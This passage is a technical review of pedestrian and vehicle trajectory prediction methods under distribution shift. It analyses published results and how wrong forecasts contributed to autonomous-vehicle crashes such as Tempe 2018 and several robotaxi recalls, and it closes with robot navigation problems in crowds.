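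The network's design helps explain why it does no better than the rule. In open space, it takes the goal's direction from the person's latest displacement, so it can forecast a change of speed but hardly a turn. It also leaves out the forces between pedestrians. A second version handles walls but needs a list of possible exits. In a hallway at the University of Trento with three exits, this version took about six seconds to identify the one a person was walking towards, which is longer than forecasts usually cover. An engineer can easily inspect the network's forces, but for a robot in open space the constant velocity model is simpler and more accurate.

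Cars obey tighter physical limits than pedestrians, so equations could help more. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* uses the bicycle model, which treats a car as two wheels a distance $L$ apart:

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\theta \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\theta \qquad \dot{\theta} = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L} \qquad \dot{v} = a$$

Here $\theta$ is the heading, $v$ the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $a$ the acceleration. Six small networks estimate the turning rate and acceleration, and a solver integrates the equations to produce six paths. Attention layers then adjust these paths to the scene, and a final layer outputs the positions. That layer can move the points freely, so the equations influence the forecast paths but don't guarantee that a car could follow them.

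The model is also trained to ignore local details of the map. It splits the numbers that encode the map into two halves. During training, it makes one forecast from both halves and another with the second half replaced by random numbers, and the training procedure penalises any difference between the two. The model learns to rely on the first half, which should hold what cities have in common, such as how junctions connect. But in one of the two main tests, all the training data came from Pittsburgh, and nothing in the procedure prevents the first half from encoding patterns specific to that city.

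The table shows best-of-six FDE six seconds ahead for models that were not trained on the test dataset. Wayformer had the lowest FDE of the networks used for comparison.

| Training data | Test data | Wayformer | Physics-guided model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, Pittsburgh only | nuScenes | 2.62 m | 2.21 m | 16% |
| Waymo | nuPlan | 2.03 m | 1.95 m | 4% |

The 16% gain is probably too favourable. The researchers divided the map features equally because that split gave the lowest error on nuScenes, which was also the test dataset. When they put 40% or 60% in the first part, the FDE was 2.57 and 2.44 metres respectively, only 2% and 7% below Wayformer's. A developer moving to a new city couldn't tune the split this way without local data, so it is safer to expect a gain of a few per cent. The model also takes 37 milliseconds per forecast, compared with 14 for Wayformer.

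### Choosing between a network and a rule

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, leave the network's design unchanged and run the constant velocity model beside it. A second network, called the routing function or router, chooses between their forecasts. Training and use work as follows:

1. For each training scene, the network and the rule both make forecasts.
2. The program updates the network according to its own error, as usual.
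3. It compares both forecasts with the recording and ranks them by ADE.
4. It updates the router so that the better forecast receives a higher score.
5. In use, where no recording of the future exists, the router scores both forecasts and the program outputs the one with the higher score.

The router's loss for one pair of forecasts in scene $s$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(s, \hat{x}_{better}) - R(s, \hat{x}_{worse})\big)$$

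where $R$ is the score. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as is usual for this loss, the loss is 0.13 when the better forecast scores 2 points higher and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

The two networks train together so that the router gets many examples of bad forecasts from the predictor, which is often worse than the rule early in training. A router trained only on the finished predictor's forecasts would have few examples in which the rule did better.

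Li and colleagues tested the method on vehicles, using MTR as the network. The table shows best-of-six errors in metres.

| Method | ADE, Waymo to Argoverse | FDE, Waymo to Argoverse | ADE, Argoverse to Waymo | FDE, Argoverse to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.85 | 12.88 | 5.03 | 9.79 |
| Constant velocity | 3.27 | 8.04 | 6.57 | 16.64 |
| Switch when three copies of MTR disagree | 4.19 | 9.98 | 6.15 | 14.97 |
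| Learned router | 3.05 | 7.14 | 4.41 | 8.38 |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.53 |

The rule beats MTR in one direction and loses to it in the other, while the router beats both in each direction. Using disagreement among three copies of MTR works less well than always using the better of MTR and the rule, possibly because copies trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

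The router can't produce a good forecast when both candidates are bad, so its ADE is still about six to seven times that of a locally trained network. MTR's errors are suspiciously large. In Feng and colleagues' tests, MTR trained on Waymo had an FDE of 3.14 metres on Argoverse 2, about a quarter of its FDE here. The two tests used different versions of Argoverse, but the size of the gap suggests that a mismatch in data format may have made MTR unusually easy to improve on.

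A later test of the ensemble seems to contradict the original result. In the study of the physics-guided model, the ensemble has an FDE of 9.21 metres on nuScenes, compared with 3.24 for MTR alone. But its score is still 9.21 with the $(1-p)^2$ probability penalty that Feng and colleagues used in their city tests, so the penalty must be zero. This suggests that the ensemble returned a single forecast with a probability of 1, while the other methods returned six. Best-of-six scoring puts a single forecast at a large disadvantage, so the result is weak evidence against the router.

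Routing can also make forecasts worse in familiar places. Suppose at a new site the network is 1 metre off in 80% of scenes and 10 metres off in the rest, while the rule is always 3 metres off. The network's average error is 2.8 metres, and a router that picks the better forecast 80% of the time reduces it to 2.0. In a familiar place, the network is 10 metres off in only 2% of scenes, so its average error is 1.18 metres, and the same router raises the error to 1.46. Li and colleagues found that routing made forecasts slightly worse when all the test data were familiar.

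### Training on many places

Feng and colleagues made MTR more accurate by combining three driving datasets, but adding datasets doesn't always help. In *AdapTraj*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained two pedestrian methods, Counter and CausalMotion, on a growing number of datasets and tested them on the Stanford dataset.

| Training data | ADE, Counter | ADE, CausalMotion |
|---|---|---|
| ETH and UCY | 1.48 | 1.56 |
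| ETH, UCY and L-CAS | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| ETH, UCY, L-CAS and SYI | 1.77 | 1.89 |

Researchers call this negative transfer. Qian and colleagues attribute it to networks averaging over the differences between sources. Another possible cause is data preparation. The average speed in SYI, combining both axes, is roughly ten times that in L-CAS, which is hard to explain by walking habits alone. If the units or frame rates differ, adding a dataset trains the network on contradictory speeds.

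Counter and CausalMotion were designed to cope with new places. Counter's ADE is only 10% higher when it trains on ETH and UCY instead of Stanford, but this is of little use because, on these figures, its error was high to begin with. Two ordinary networks, LBEBM and PECNet, are still more accurate after the same change of training data, with ADEs of 0.85 and 1.20.

Qian and colleagues' method, AdapTraj, trains separate parts of the network to extract the features that all the source datasets share and the features specific to each one. For a track from a new place, another part estimates the place-specific features from what it learned about the sources. They report that it made smaller errors than earlier methods on four datasets.

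Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Aligned Network for Generalized Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, instead try to make the network's features, which include the influence of neighbours, similar across source datasets. At each observed time step, they measure how much the features from two source datasets differ, and they add the sum of these differences to the training loss. They report that their method outperforms earlier ones on the ETH and UCY, Stanford and basketball recordings.

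Aligning features can help when past movements differ between places, but it doesn't solve the problem of people moving differently after the same past movements. If most walkers veer left at one site and go straight at another, alignment can remove the information that distinguishes the sites, and the network then has to forecast a mixture of the two paths at both.

OmniTraj relies on much more data. Gao and colleagues assembled 859 hours of human motion from twelve datasets. They trained the model on ten and tested it on the other two, the Stanford Drone Dataset and Trajnet++. The recordings have different frame rates, which an ordinary network can't distinguish.

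OmniTraj therefore takes the frame rate $r$ as an input. A small network converts the rate into a vector, and the program adds this to each vector that represents the observed movement. Later layers can then interpret the same displacement differently at different rates. In the basketball test, adding the vector reduced the minADE from 1.87 to 1.18 metres, but supplying the rate as a separate input item reduced it only to 1.74. TrajSDE, which models motion in continuous time to avoid depending on a frame rate, had an error of 1.71.

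| Network, no training on the test dataset | ADE, Trajnet++ | ADE, Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Transmotion | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| OmniTraj, trained on tracks only | 1.57 | 1.91 |
| OmniTraj, trained with body poses and bounding boxes too | 1.01 | 0.93 |

Multi-Transmotion also learned from several datasets, but it assumes a fixed frame rate. Part of OmniTraj's advantage may therefore come from having the correct speeds, which a developer could also get by resampling the tracks. The comparison doesn't include the constant velocity model, which needs no special input to handle a new frame rate. The improvement from body poses is more surprising, because Gao and colleagues used the poses only in training.

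### Using recordings from the new place

Local recordings can contain information that no other training data do, such as which doorway most people use. A robot can collect them without human labelling, because 4.8 seconds after each forecast it has observed where the person went. However, the data will also include tracking errors.

The usual way to use local recordings is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on them. Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma (2025), in *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context*, offer an alternative called TrajICL, which leaves the parameters unchanged and gives the network examples of what earlier people did:

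1. The program stores tracks from the site, including what each person did next.
2. It compares the current person's recent track with the start of each stored one. The comparison combines the squared differences in position and in velocity.
3. The network makes a first set of forecasts, with the most similar examples as additional input.
4. The program adds these forecasts to the person's recent track, searches for stored tracks that match the whole path, and runs the network again with the new examples.

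The second search helps separate people who approach a junction the same way but leave it differently. The network also receives each example's similarity rank and its position relative to the person. On Stanford, random examples reduce the FDE from 18.9 to 16.4 pixels, and examples chosen by the two-stage search reduce it to 14.8.

Fujii and colleagues first trained the network on computer-generated street scenes. They took the first 80% of people to appear in each test scene as local data and tested on the rest. The table compares the best-of-20 FDE of TrajICL with that of fine-tuning all the network's parameters.

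| Test data | No local data | Fine-tuning, all local data | TrajICL, all local data | Fine-tuning, 10% | TrajICL, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, pixels | 18.9 | 13.6 | 14.8 | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| WildTrack, pixels | 36.3 | 34.5 | 28.3 | 39.4 | 35.0 |
| JRDB, image coordinates | 3.32 | 2.87 | 2.68 | 4.56 | 3.24 |
| JTA, metres | 1.97 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 1.09 | 0.96 |

With all the local data, TrajICL and fine-tuning are each more accurate on two of the four datasets. With only 10% of the data, TrajICL is more accurate on all four, and fine-tuning makes the network less accurate on WildTrack and JRDB than it was without local data. The network probably overfits, since a few people can't represent everyone who uses a site. LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the network, reduces this loss of accuracy, with an FDE of 34.8 on WildTrack and 3.63 on JRDB.

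TrajICL suits a fixed camera, or a robot that returns to the same corridor and knows its position there. A car driving down a street for the first time has no earlier tracks to use. The examples can also become outdated. If a door closes for repairs, the most similar tracks may still lead through it. The people in each test appeared soon after those in the stored examples, so these results don't show how well examples work a day later.

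Online adaptation changes the predictor while it runs. A simple version could update the probability of each path as people pass. Suppose the training site taught a predictor that 70% of walkers veer left, and the developer gives this belief the weight of 20 observed people. If everyone at the new site goes straight, the predicted share of left turns after $n$ people is

$$\frac{14}{20 + n}$$

The predicted share of people turning left is 35% after 20 people and 10% after 120. If the original estimate had the weight of only two people, the share would fall to 6% after the first 20, but it would rise to 24% if a group of five then turned left together. Faster adaptation makes the predictor more sensitive to unusual people and tracking errors. A predictor that keeps changing also differs from the version the developer tested.

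Good evidence on online adaptation is scarcer. Huang and colleagues compare their method with a meta-learning method by Ivanovic and colleagues. Meta-learning trains a network to adapt from a few observations. The meta-learning method's ADE over the 20 transfers was 0.52 metres, higher than the 0.49 of the network with the constant velocity model. But Huang and colleagues tested the meta-learning method before it had adapted to the new scene, so the comparison doesn't show how much adaptation would have helped.

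### Matching the method to the shift

Before trying any of these methods, a developer should check the units and frame rate, because several of the largest improvements may come partly from correcting mismatched data. If the new site has no recordings yet, starting from a handcrafted rule takes little work and limits some large errors. Once some local tracks are available, giving them to the predictor as examples is safer than fine-tuning on them until there are enough to represent the people who use the site.

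| Method | Shift it suits | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity model with a learned correction | New walking speeds or main directions | None |
| Network structured as a social force model | Open space, when no real training recordings exist | None in open space, a list of exits where there are walls |
| Physics-guided vehicle model | A new city with the same map format | None, though the published version used test data to choose its settings |
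| Router between a network and a rule | A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar scenes | None |
| Training on many datasets, with the frame rate as an input | A new sensor or frame rate, or sites that resemble some of the sources | None |
| Local examples, as in TrajICL | A new layout that the machine observes repeatedly | Some earlier tracks from the same spot |
| Fine-tuning | A lasting change in layout or behaviour | Enough tracks to represent the site, with others kept for testing |
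| Online adaptation | Habits that differ from the training site or change over time | None at the start, then a steady supply of reliable tracks |

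## How a wrong forecast leads to unsafe driving

None of these methods removes every wrong forecast, but most wrong forecasts do no harm. If a car predicts that a pedestrian will turn left along the pavement and he turns right, the car drives past either way. A wrong forecast becomes dangerous when it changes what the planner does and leaves too little time to correct the plan.

### From the forecast to the brakes

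A car at 40 km/h covers 11.1 metres per second. If its software and brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and it then slows at 6 m/s², it travels 3.3 metres before the brakes act and 10.3 metres while braking. It can therefore stop in time only for a person at least 13.6 metres away.

Now suppose a wrong forecast keeps that person on the pavement for another half second after they have set off into the road. The car covers a further 5.6 metres at full speed and reaches them at about 29 km/h. More generally, if a car at speed $v$ could just have stopped with a deceleration $a$, and a wrong forecast delays braking by $\Delta t$, it hits the person at

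$$v_{hit} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\Delta t}$$

until the delay is so long that the car doesn't brake at all.

| Extra delay | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 13 km/h |
| 0.25 s | 21 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 29 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 36 km/h |
| 1 s | 40 km/h |

Because of the square root, the first tenth of a second of delay is the most harmful, so a predictor that corrects its forecast quickly can still be too late.

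The opposite failure is to brake when nobody is going to step out. A planner needs some rule for how likely a collision must be before it brakes. If a needless emergency stop costs $C_{stop}$, a collision costs $C_{hit}$ and braking always prevents the collision, it should brake when the probability $p$ that the person steps out satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{stop}}{C_{stop} + C_{hit}}$$

If a collision counts as 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake for anyone whose probability of crossing is above about 2%. A confident but wrong predictor might give a person who is about to cross a probability of 0.5%, and the car would keep its speed until they were visibly moving. A predictor whose forecasts are too spread out might give everyone on the pavement 5%, and the car would brake for all of them. The fan of 20 straight paths described earlier would have the same effect.

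Needless stops can also injure people. If the car brakes to a stop from 40 km/h and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard, that driver will hit it from behind at 29 km/h. The speed is the same as in the first example because this driver also brakes half a second too late.

### Tempe, 2018

The most detailed public account of a wrong forecast is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In the crash it describes, an Uber test car was travelling at about 72 km/h at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road in front of it, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h and she died.

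The sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Uber's software forecast the path of each detected object as follows:

1. It classified the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It gave the object a goal typical of its class and position, such as following the lane it was in.
3. It combined this goal with the object's earlier positions to produce several possible paths.
4. If the classification changed, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

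Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either.

| Time before impact | Classification | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates between the two |
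| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The pedestrian was walking across the road throughout, but until 1.2 seconds before impact every forecast had her either standing still or moving along it. NTSB attributes this partly to a design that "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". By NTSB's own description, however, the software could forecast a crossing between junctions from a pedestrian's observed velocity, provided that it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, and each time it changed her classification, it erased the record of movement that would have shown where she was going. The constant velocity model, applied to one unbroken track, can make a forecast without classifying the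 object.

A correct forecast would have helped even if it had come late. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. If, at any time in the first three seconds after detecting the pedestrian, the software had recognised that she was crossing, the car could have stopped without an emergency manoeuvre.

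A separate failure followed after the software detected the danger. Uber had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and start to slow gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

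Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police estimated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it in roughly 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. Uber had added the delay to guard against false alarms, but it removed the last chance to recover after the system failed to forecast a real collision.

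The car also had a factory-fitted emergency braking system from Volvo, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With the system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so the real system might have done worse.

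NTSB names the safety operator, not the forecast, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react if she had been watching the road. NTSB also lists Uber's poor management of safety risks among the contributing factors. It mentions goals and tracking histories when describing path prediction but doesn't say whether any part of the predictor was learned. The place was familiar, because Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The unusual thing was a person on foot with a bicycle, crossing where the software did not account for people crossing.

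After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent a collision.

### Four recalls over wrong forecasts

Companies that find a safety defect in vehicles on US roads file a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In four short reports, robotaxi companies describe a wrong forecast that led to a crash. None specifies whether the predictor was learned or handcrafted, so the reports can't show which kind is safer, but they give examples of situations in which a predictor fails on streets where the company already operates.

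Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the clearest case of delayed braking. In March 2023, an articulated bus pulled out in front of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The car's software had detected both sections of the bus, but then the rear section hid the front one. When the bus slowed down, the software still predicted its motion as if the hidden front section were moving forward and pulling the rear section with it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

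The rear section was in full view throughout. A constant velocity forecast based on that section alone would also have put the slowing bus too far ahead, but each new measurement would have reduced the error. The more elaborate forecast relied on something the sensors could no longer check. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so an earlier version's good record on the same streets would not have revealed it.

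Cruise's recall of the previous year concerned needless braking. In June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car approached at about 40 mph (64 km/h), where the limit was 25 mph, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, into the Cruise car's path, so the Cruise car braked hard in the junction to avoid a front-end collision. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear corner.

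The car was in a lane that suggested a right turn, but it was going too fast to make one without braking first. On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car at 64 km/h can't follow a bend with a radius of less than about 47 metres, and most city corners are much tighter. A rule that moves every car along its lane would also have wrongly predicted the turn, whereas the constant velocity model would have predicted that the car would go straight through the junction.

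Cruise defends the decision to brake, saying that two collisions were possible and the software avoided the one likely to be more serious. It cites a police report in which police found the other driver most at fault, and it counts only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. But it disabled these turns until it had updated the software, and it says the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

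In Phoenix in December 2023, Waymo's software failed twice within minutes to avoid the same pickup truck. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards with its wheels turned, so that it stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the pickup too. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

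Waymo says that its software may have wrongly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this way, but does not say what the wrong prediction was. The predictor may have relied on the direction the pickup was facing. The bicycle model of a car, used in some physics-guided networks, assumes that a vehicle moves in the direction it points, as nearly every vehicle on the road does. For a vehicle moving at 10 m/s and pointing 10 degrees away from its direction of travel, that assumption produces an error of 5.2 metres after three seconds. The constant velocity model would have no error, since it uses only the change in position.

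Unlike human drivers, cars in a fleet run the same software, so they can make the same mistake in the same situation, as the second collision shows. One rare object can therefore cause several crashes before engineers hear about the first.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) is the only one of the four to mention the predictor's confidence. In April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, without injuries. The recall describes a vehicle that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would continue into the lane. It would then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time when the vehicle stopped.

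It was reasonable to predict that a car edging forward would pull out, because many do, but it was a mistake to plan as though it could do nothing else. If the predictor had given each outcome a substantial probability, the planner could have chosen a path that was safe whether or not the car pulled out, perhaps by slowing slightly. A best-of-six score might not reflect this mistake at all, because it is calculated without the probabilities.

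At higher speeds, a car has less room to recover from a wrong forecast. With the delay and braking from the first example, it needs 14 metres to stop from 25 mph and 32 metres from 40 mph. Zoox used lower speeds as a temporary safeguard. It first paused all its driverless vehicles, then restarted those in areas with speeds below 40 mph while it tested a software update for the rest.

### A child who came from behind a car

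A superficially similar collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 may have had little to do with prediction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign near a primary school at about 8:30 a.m. A nine-year-old got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, went round its front and crossed the road quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, causing minor injuries.

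In a blog post quoted in Newsmax's *US Probes Waymo After Child Struck Near School* (2026), Waymo said that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Neither a learned nor a handcrafted predictor can forecast the path of someone the sensors have not detected. In Tempe, by contrast, the car had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and a better forecast could have saved her.

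By a rough estimate from Waymo's figures, the child was in view for about 1.1 seconds, during which the car covered 6.5 metres. This allows for a 0.3-second delay before braking, then 0.8 seconds and 4.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph at 6 m/s². A pedestrian predictor that needs eight positions as input, at intervals of 0.4 seconds, would have had at most three.

The car could have slowed down earlier to allow for what it could not see. Under the same assumptions, a car travelling at 15 mph would have needed 5.8 metres to stop, and would have halted about 70 cm short of the point of impact. The crash happened about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, where the limit was 25 mph, so 17 mph was within the limit. The stopping estimate depends on Waymo's own account and an assumed braking rate, but it suggests that a small reduction in speed could have helped more than any improvement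 in the forecast.

Waymo also said that, according to a computer model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That comparison concerns how quickly the car reacted, not whether a careful driver would have approached a line of cars outside a school at 17 mph.

On that second point, NHTSA is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Its *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 28 January, places the child behind a double-parked SUV. Using video, NTSB later described a queue of traffic instead. The difference could affect what a cautious driver should have expected, since people often get out of double-parked cars.

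The car's forecasts are not public. NHTSA asked for video of the incident alongside the car's planned path and the predicted trajectories of relevant road users, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The forecasts might show, for instance, whether the car had been tracking other children and changed its speed because of them.

Both inquiries appear to be open. The NTSB's findings of 3 March 2026 are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later Straits Times article about a separate investigation, mentions NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry but reports no outcome.

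### Displacement error and driving performance

Developers have to judge which forecasts will cause trouble before a crash happens, and displacement error is a poor guide. Suppose a predictor updates its forecast ten times a second. A person stands at the kerb for ten seconds and then sets off at 1.3 metres per second, but the forecast takes half a second to reflect the change. Five forecasts are wrong, with an ADE of 3.38 metres each, and about 100 are right. The average error is only about 16 cm, but the half-second delay is enough to cause the 29 km/h collision in the first example.

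Closed-loop tests can detect such errors because the car acts on its forecasts. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, used them to find out whether predictors with lower displacement error also make a car drive better. They describe each step of a drive with two functions:

$$s^{car}_{t+1} = T_1(s_t,\, a_t) \qquad\qquad s^{others}_{t+1} = T_2(s_t)$$

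Here $s_t$ is the state of everyone on the road and $a_t$ is the forecast. The planner $T_1$ turns the forecast into the car's next movement, and $T_2$ determines how other road users respond to the situation. In a recording, the car's next movement is already fixed, regardless of $a_t$. The team calls this difference between real driving and a recording the dynamics gap. Because of this gap, an open-loop test never puts a predictor in the situations that its own mistakes would create.

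Researchers ran eight predictors in a traffic simulator with maps of real places. The simplest two assumed constant velocity and constant acceleration. Two others looked up the most similar recorded trajectories, and the remaining four were neural networks, including Social LSTM and LaneGCN. The predictors that needed data used recordings from the same simulator. The researchers combined each predictor with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO avoids collisions using velocity obstacles and uses one forecast per step. DESPOT searches through many possible futures and accounts for uncertainty. The planners controlled only the car's speed, while a separate program steered it along a fixed path.

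In each experiment, the team tested each predictor in 50 driving scenarios. They scored the drives by averaging safety, average speed and smoothness, each scaled from 0 to 1. Collisions were rare when the car used DESPOT, so they measured safety by the share of time steps in which the car was within 1 metre of another road user.

If lower displacement error led to better driving, the correlation between the two would be close to −1. The published changes in correlation imply the following values:

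| Planner | ADE on recorded data | ADE measured while driving |
|---|---|---|
| RVO | about 0 | −0.77 |
| DESPOT | +0.65 | −0.51 |

Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data was unrelated to driving performance with the RVO planner. With the DESPOT planner, vehicles using less accurate predictors tended to drive better, but the researchers reject this relationship as implausible and statistically unsupported. When they measured the error during the drives, vehicles using more accurate predictors drove better.

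With only eight predictors, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.77 is. The study is therefore good evidence that a ranking on recorded data can fail to hold in driving, but weaker evidence that measuring the same error in a simulator solves the problem, especially for the more capable planner.

The team also concludes that the dynamics gap explains 77% of the mismatch under RVO and 70% under DESPOT. These percentages are not parts of a whole, because under RVO the effect of the dynamics gap and the effect of scoring the best of six forecasts instead of one together exceed the entire mismatch. The change in scoring shifted the correlation by 0.70, nearly as much as the dynamics gap did.

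The predictor's speed also mattered. DESPOT needs many forecasts for each decision, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to search. The team slowed down the simulated world to show how each predictor would perform with more time.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Driving score, real time | World 10 times slower | World 30 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
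| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a transformer | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 24 ms | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest recorded trajectories | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the constant velocity model led the best network by about 0.1. With 30 times as much computing time, the LSTM did slightly better than the constant velocity model, although differences of less than 0.01 over 50 scenarios may be chance. These results support using handcrafted predictors in planners that need thousands of forecasts a second. They don't apply to RVO, which gave identical results at every speed because it needs only one forecast per step. Faster processors would also narrow the gap.

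The combined score averages safety, speed and smoothness, so a car can score well overall despite a low safety score. A car with 0.4 for safety and 1.0 for both speed and smoothness would average 0.8, which is higher than any result in the table. Judging whether a predictor is safe would require separate figures for near misses, how hard the car braked, and how often it stopped for no reason.

Measuring displacement error in a closed-loop test has a further weakness, because a forecast can cause the behaviour it predicts. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb will cross only if the car slows down. If the predictor forecasts that she will wait, the car keeps going and she waits. If it forecasts that she will cross, the car slows down and she crosses. Both forecasts are accurate, but a car that always makes the first never gives way, and a car that always makes the second stops for everyone near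 a kerb. Displacement error can't distinguish either car from one that drives sensibly.

A simulator also limits which failures can occur. Tran and colleagues trained and tested their predictors in the same simulator, with perfect perception, so their results don't directly show how the predictors would perform in unfamiliar places. The simulated road users follow a hand-designed motion model, which the team acknowledges differs from real behaviour. Some of them break the rules, but a test will include an unusual case, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, only if someone thinks to add it.

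## What wrong forecasts do to robots that move among people

A delivery or service robot moves at about walking pace, so it can often stop in time even when its forecast is wrong. At 0.8 m/s, with a 0.3-second delay and a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s², it stops in 56 cm, whereas the car in the earlier example needs 13.6 metres from 40 km/h. But the robot works much closer to people. If someone walks towards it at 1.3 m/s, the gap shrinks by about a metre in half a second, and in a corridor the gap may start at only two or three metres.

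A corridor has no lanes, so the lane-following rule for cars has no equivalent there. People also step aside for a robot, slow down or stop to look at it, so the robot's own motion changes what it has to predict. Pedestrians react to cars too, but traffic rules often determine who gives way, whereas a robot and a person in a corridor have to work it out each time.

### Freezing and dancing

In the freezing robot problem, a robot in a crowd stops, or keeps making needless detours, because its planner rates every way forward as unsafe. Constant velocity forecasts can cause this even in an easy situation. Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. The robot and each person are 60 cm wide, leaving a 60 cm gap between the people and another on either side of them. The planner requires 10 cm of clearance on each side of the robot, so it needs a gap of 80 cm,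 wider than any of the three.

If both people keep their present velocities, no gap becomes wide enough, and the robot stops. Real people would probably each move 10 cm outwards, which would widen the middle gap to 80 cm. In a steady stream of people, the robot could remain stopped until the stream ends. More certain forecasts would not help, since the planner in this example already treats them as exact.

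The reciprocal dance happens when two people meet head-on, step to the same side, and then both step back. A robot can get caught in it too if, for example, it and a person both move towards the same wall at 0.3 m/s. After 0.4 seconds each has moved 12 cm, and the constant velocity model predicts that the person will be 42 cm from their original line one second later. The other side now looks clear, so the robot turns back. But the person has also noticed the conflict and turns back. The model extends this new movement too, and the robot reverses again. A forecast that included the person's response would show that the robot only has to pick a side and keep to it.

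Mavrogiannis and colleagues keep the constant velocity forecasts and correct the problem in the planner. They use the angle $\theta^i$ of the line from the robot to person $i$, which turns as the two pass each other. For a planned path of $N$ steps, the winding number is the total turn as a fraction of a full circle:

$$\lambda^i = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta\theta^i_k$$

The planner favours paths with a high value of $(\lambda^i)^2$, averaged across the people in front of the robot. A path that turns the line between the robot and a person by 60 degrees scores 0.028, but one that turns it 60 degrees and then back again scores zero. Changing sides is therefore penalised more heavily as the robot gets closer to someone.

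In simulations with four people who avoided each other using a learned policy, this addition raised the average closest distance from 0.80 to 1.09 metres and shortened the trip from 11.9 to 10.7 seconds. When the simulated people followed ORCA, the velocity-obstacle model, the distance rose only from 0.61 to 0.64 metres. The forecasts assumed constant velocity throughout, so these gains came from the planner. The method depends on people cooperating with the robot. In the team's laboratory tests, people were told to treat the robot as a walking human, and the team expects the method to cope badly with people who are distracted or in a hurry.

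### One planner with several predictors

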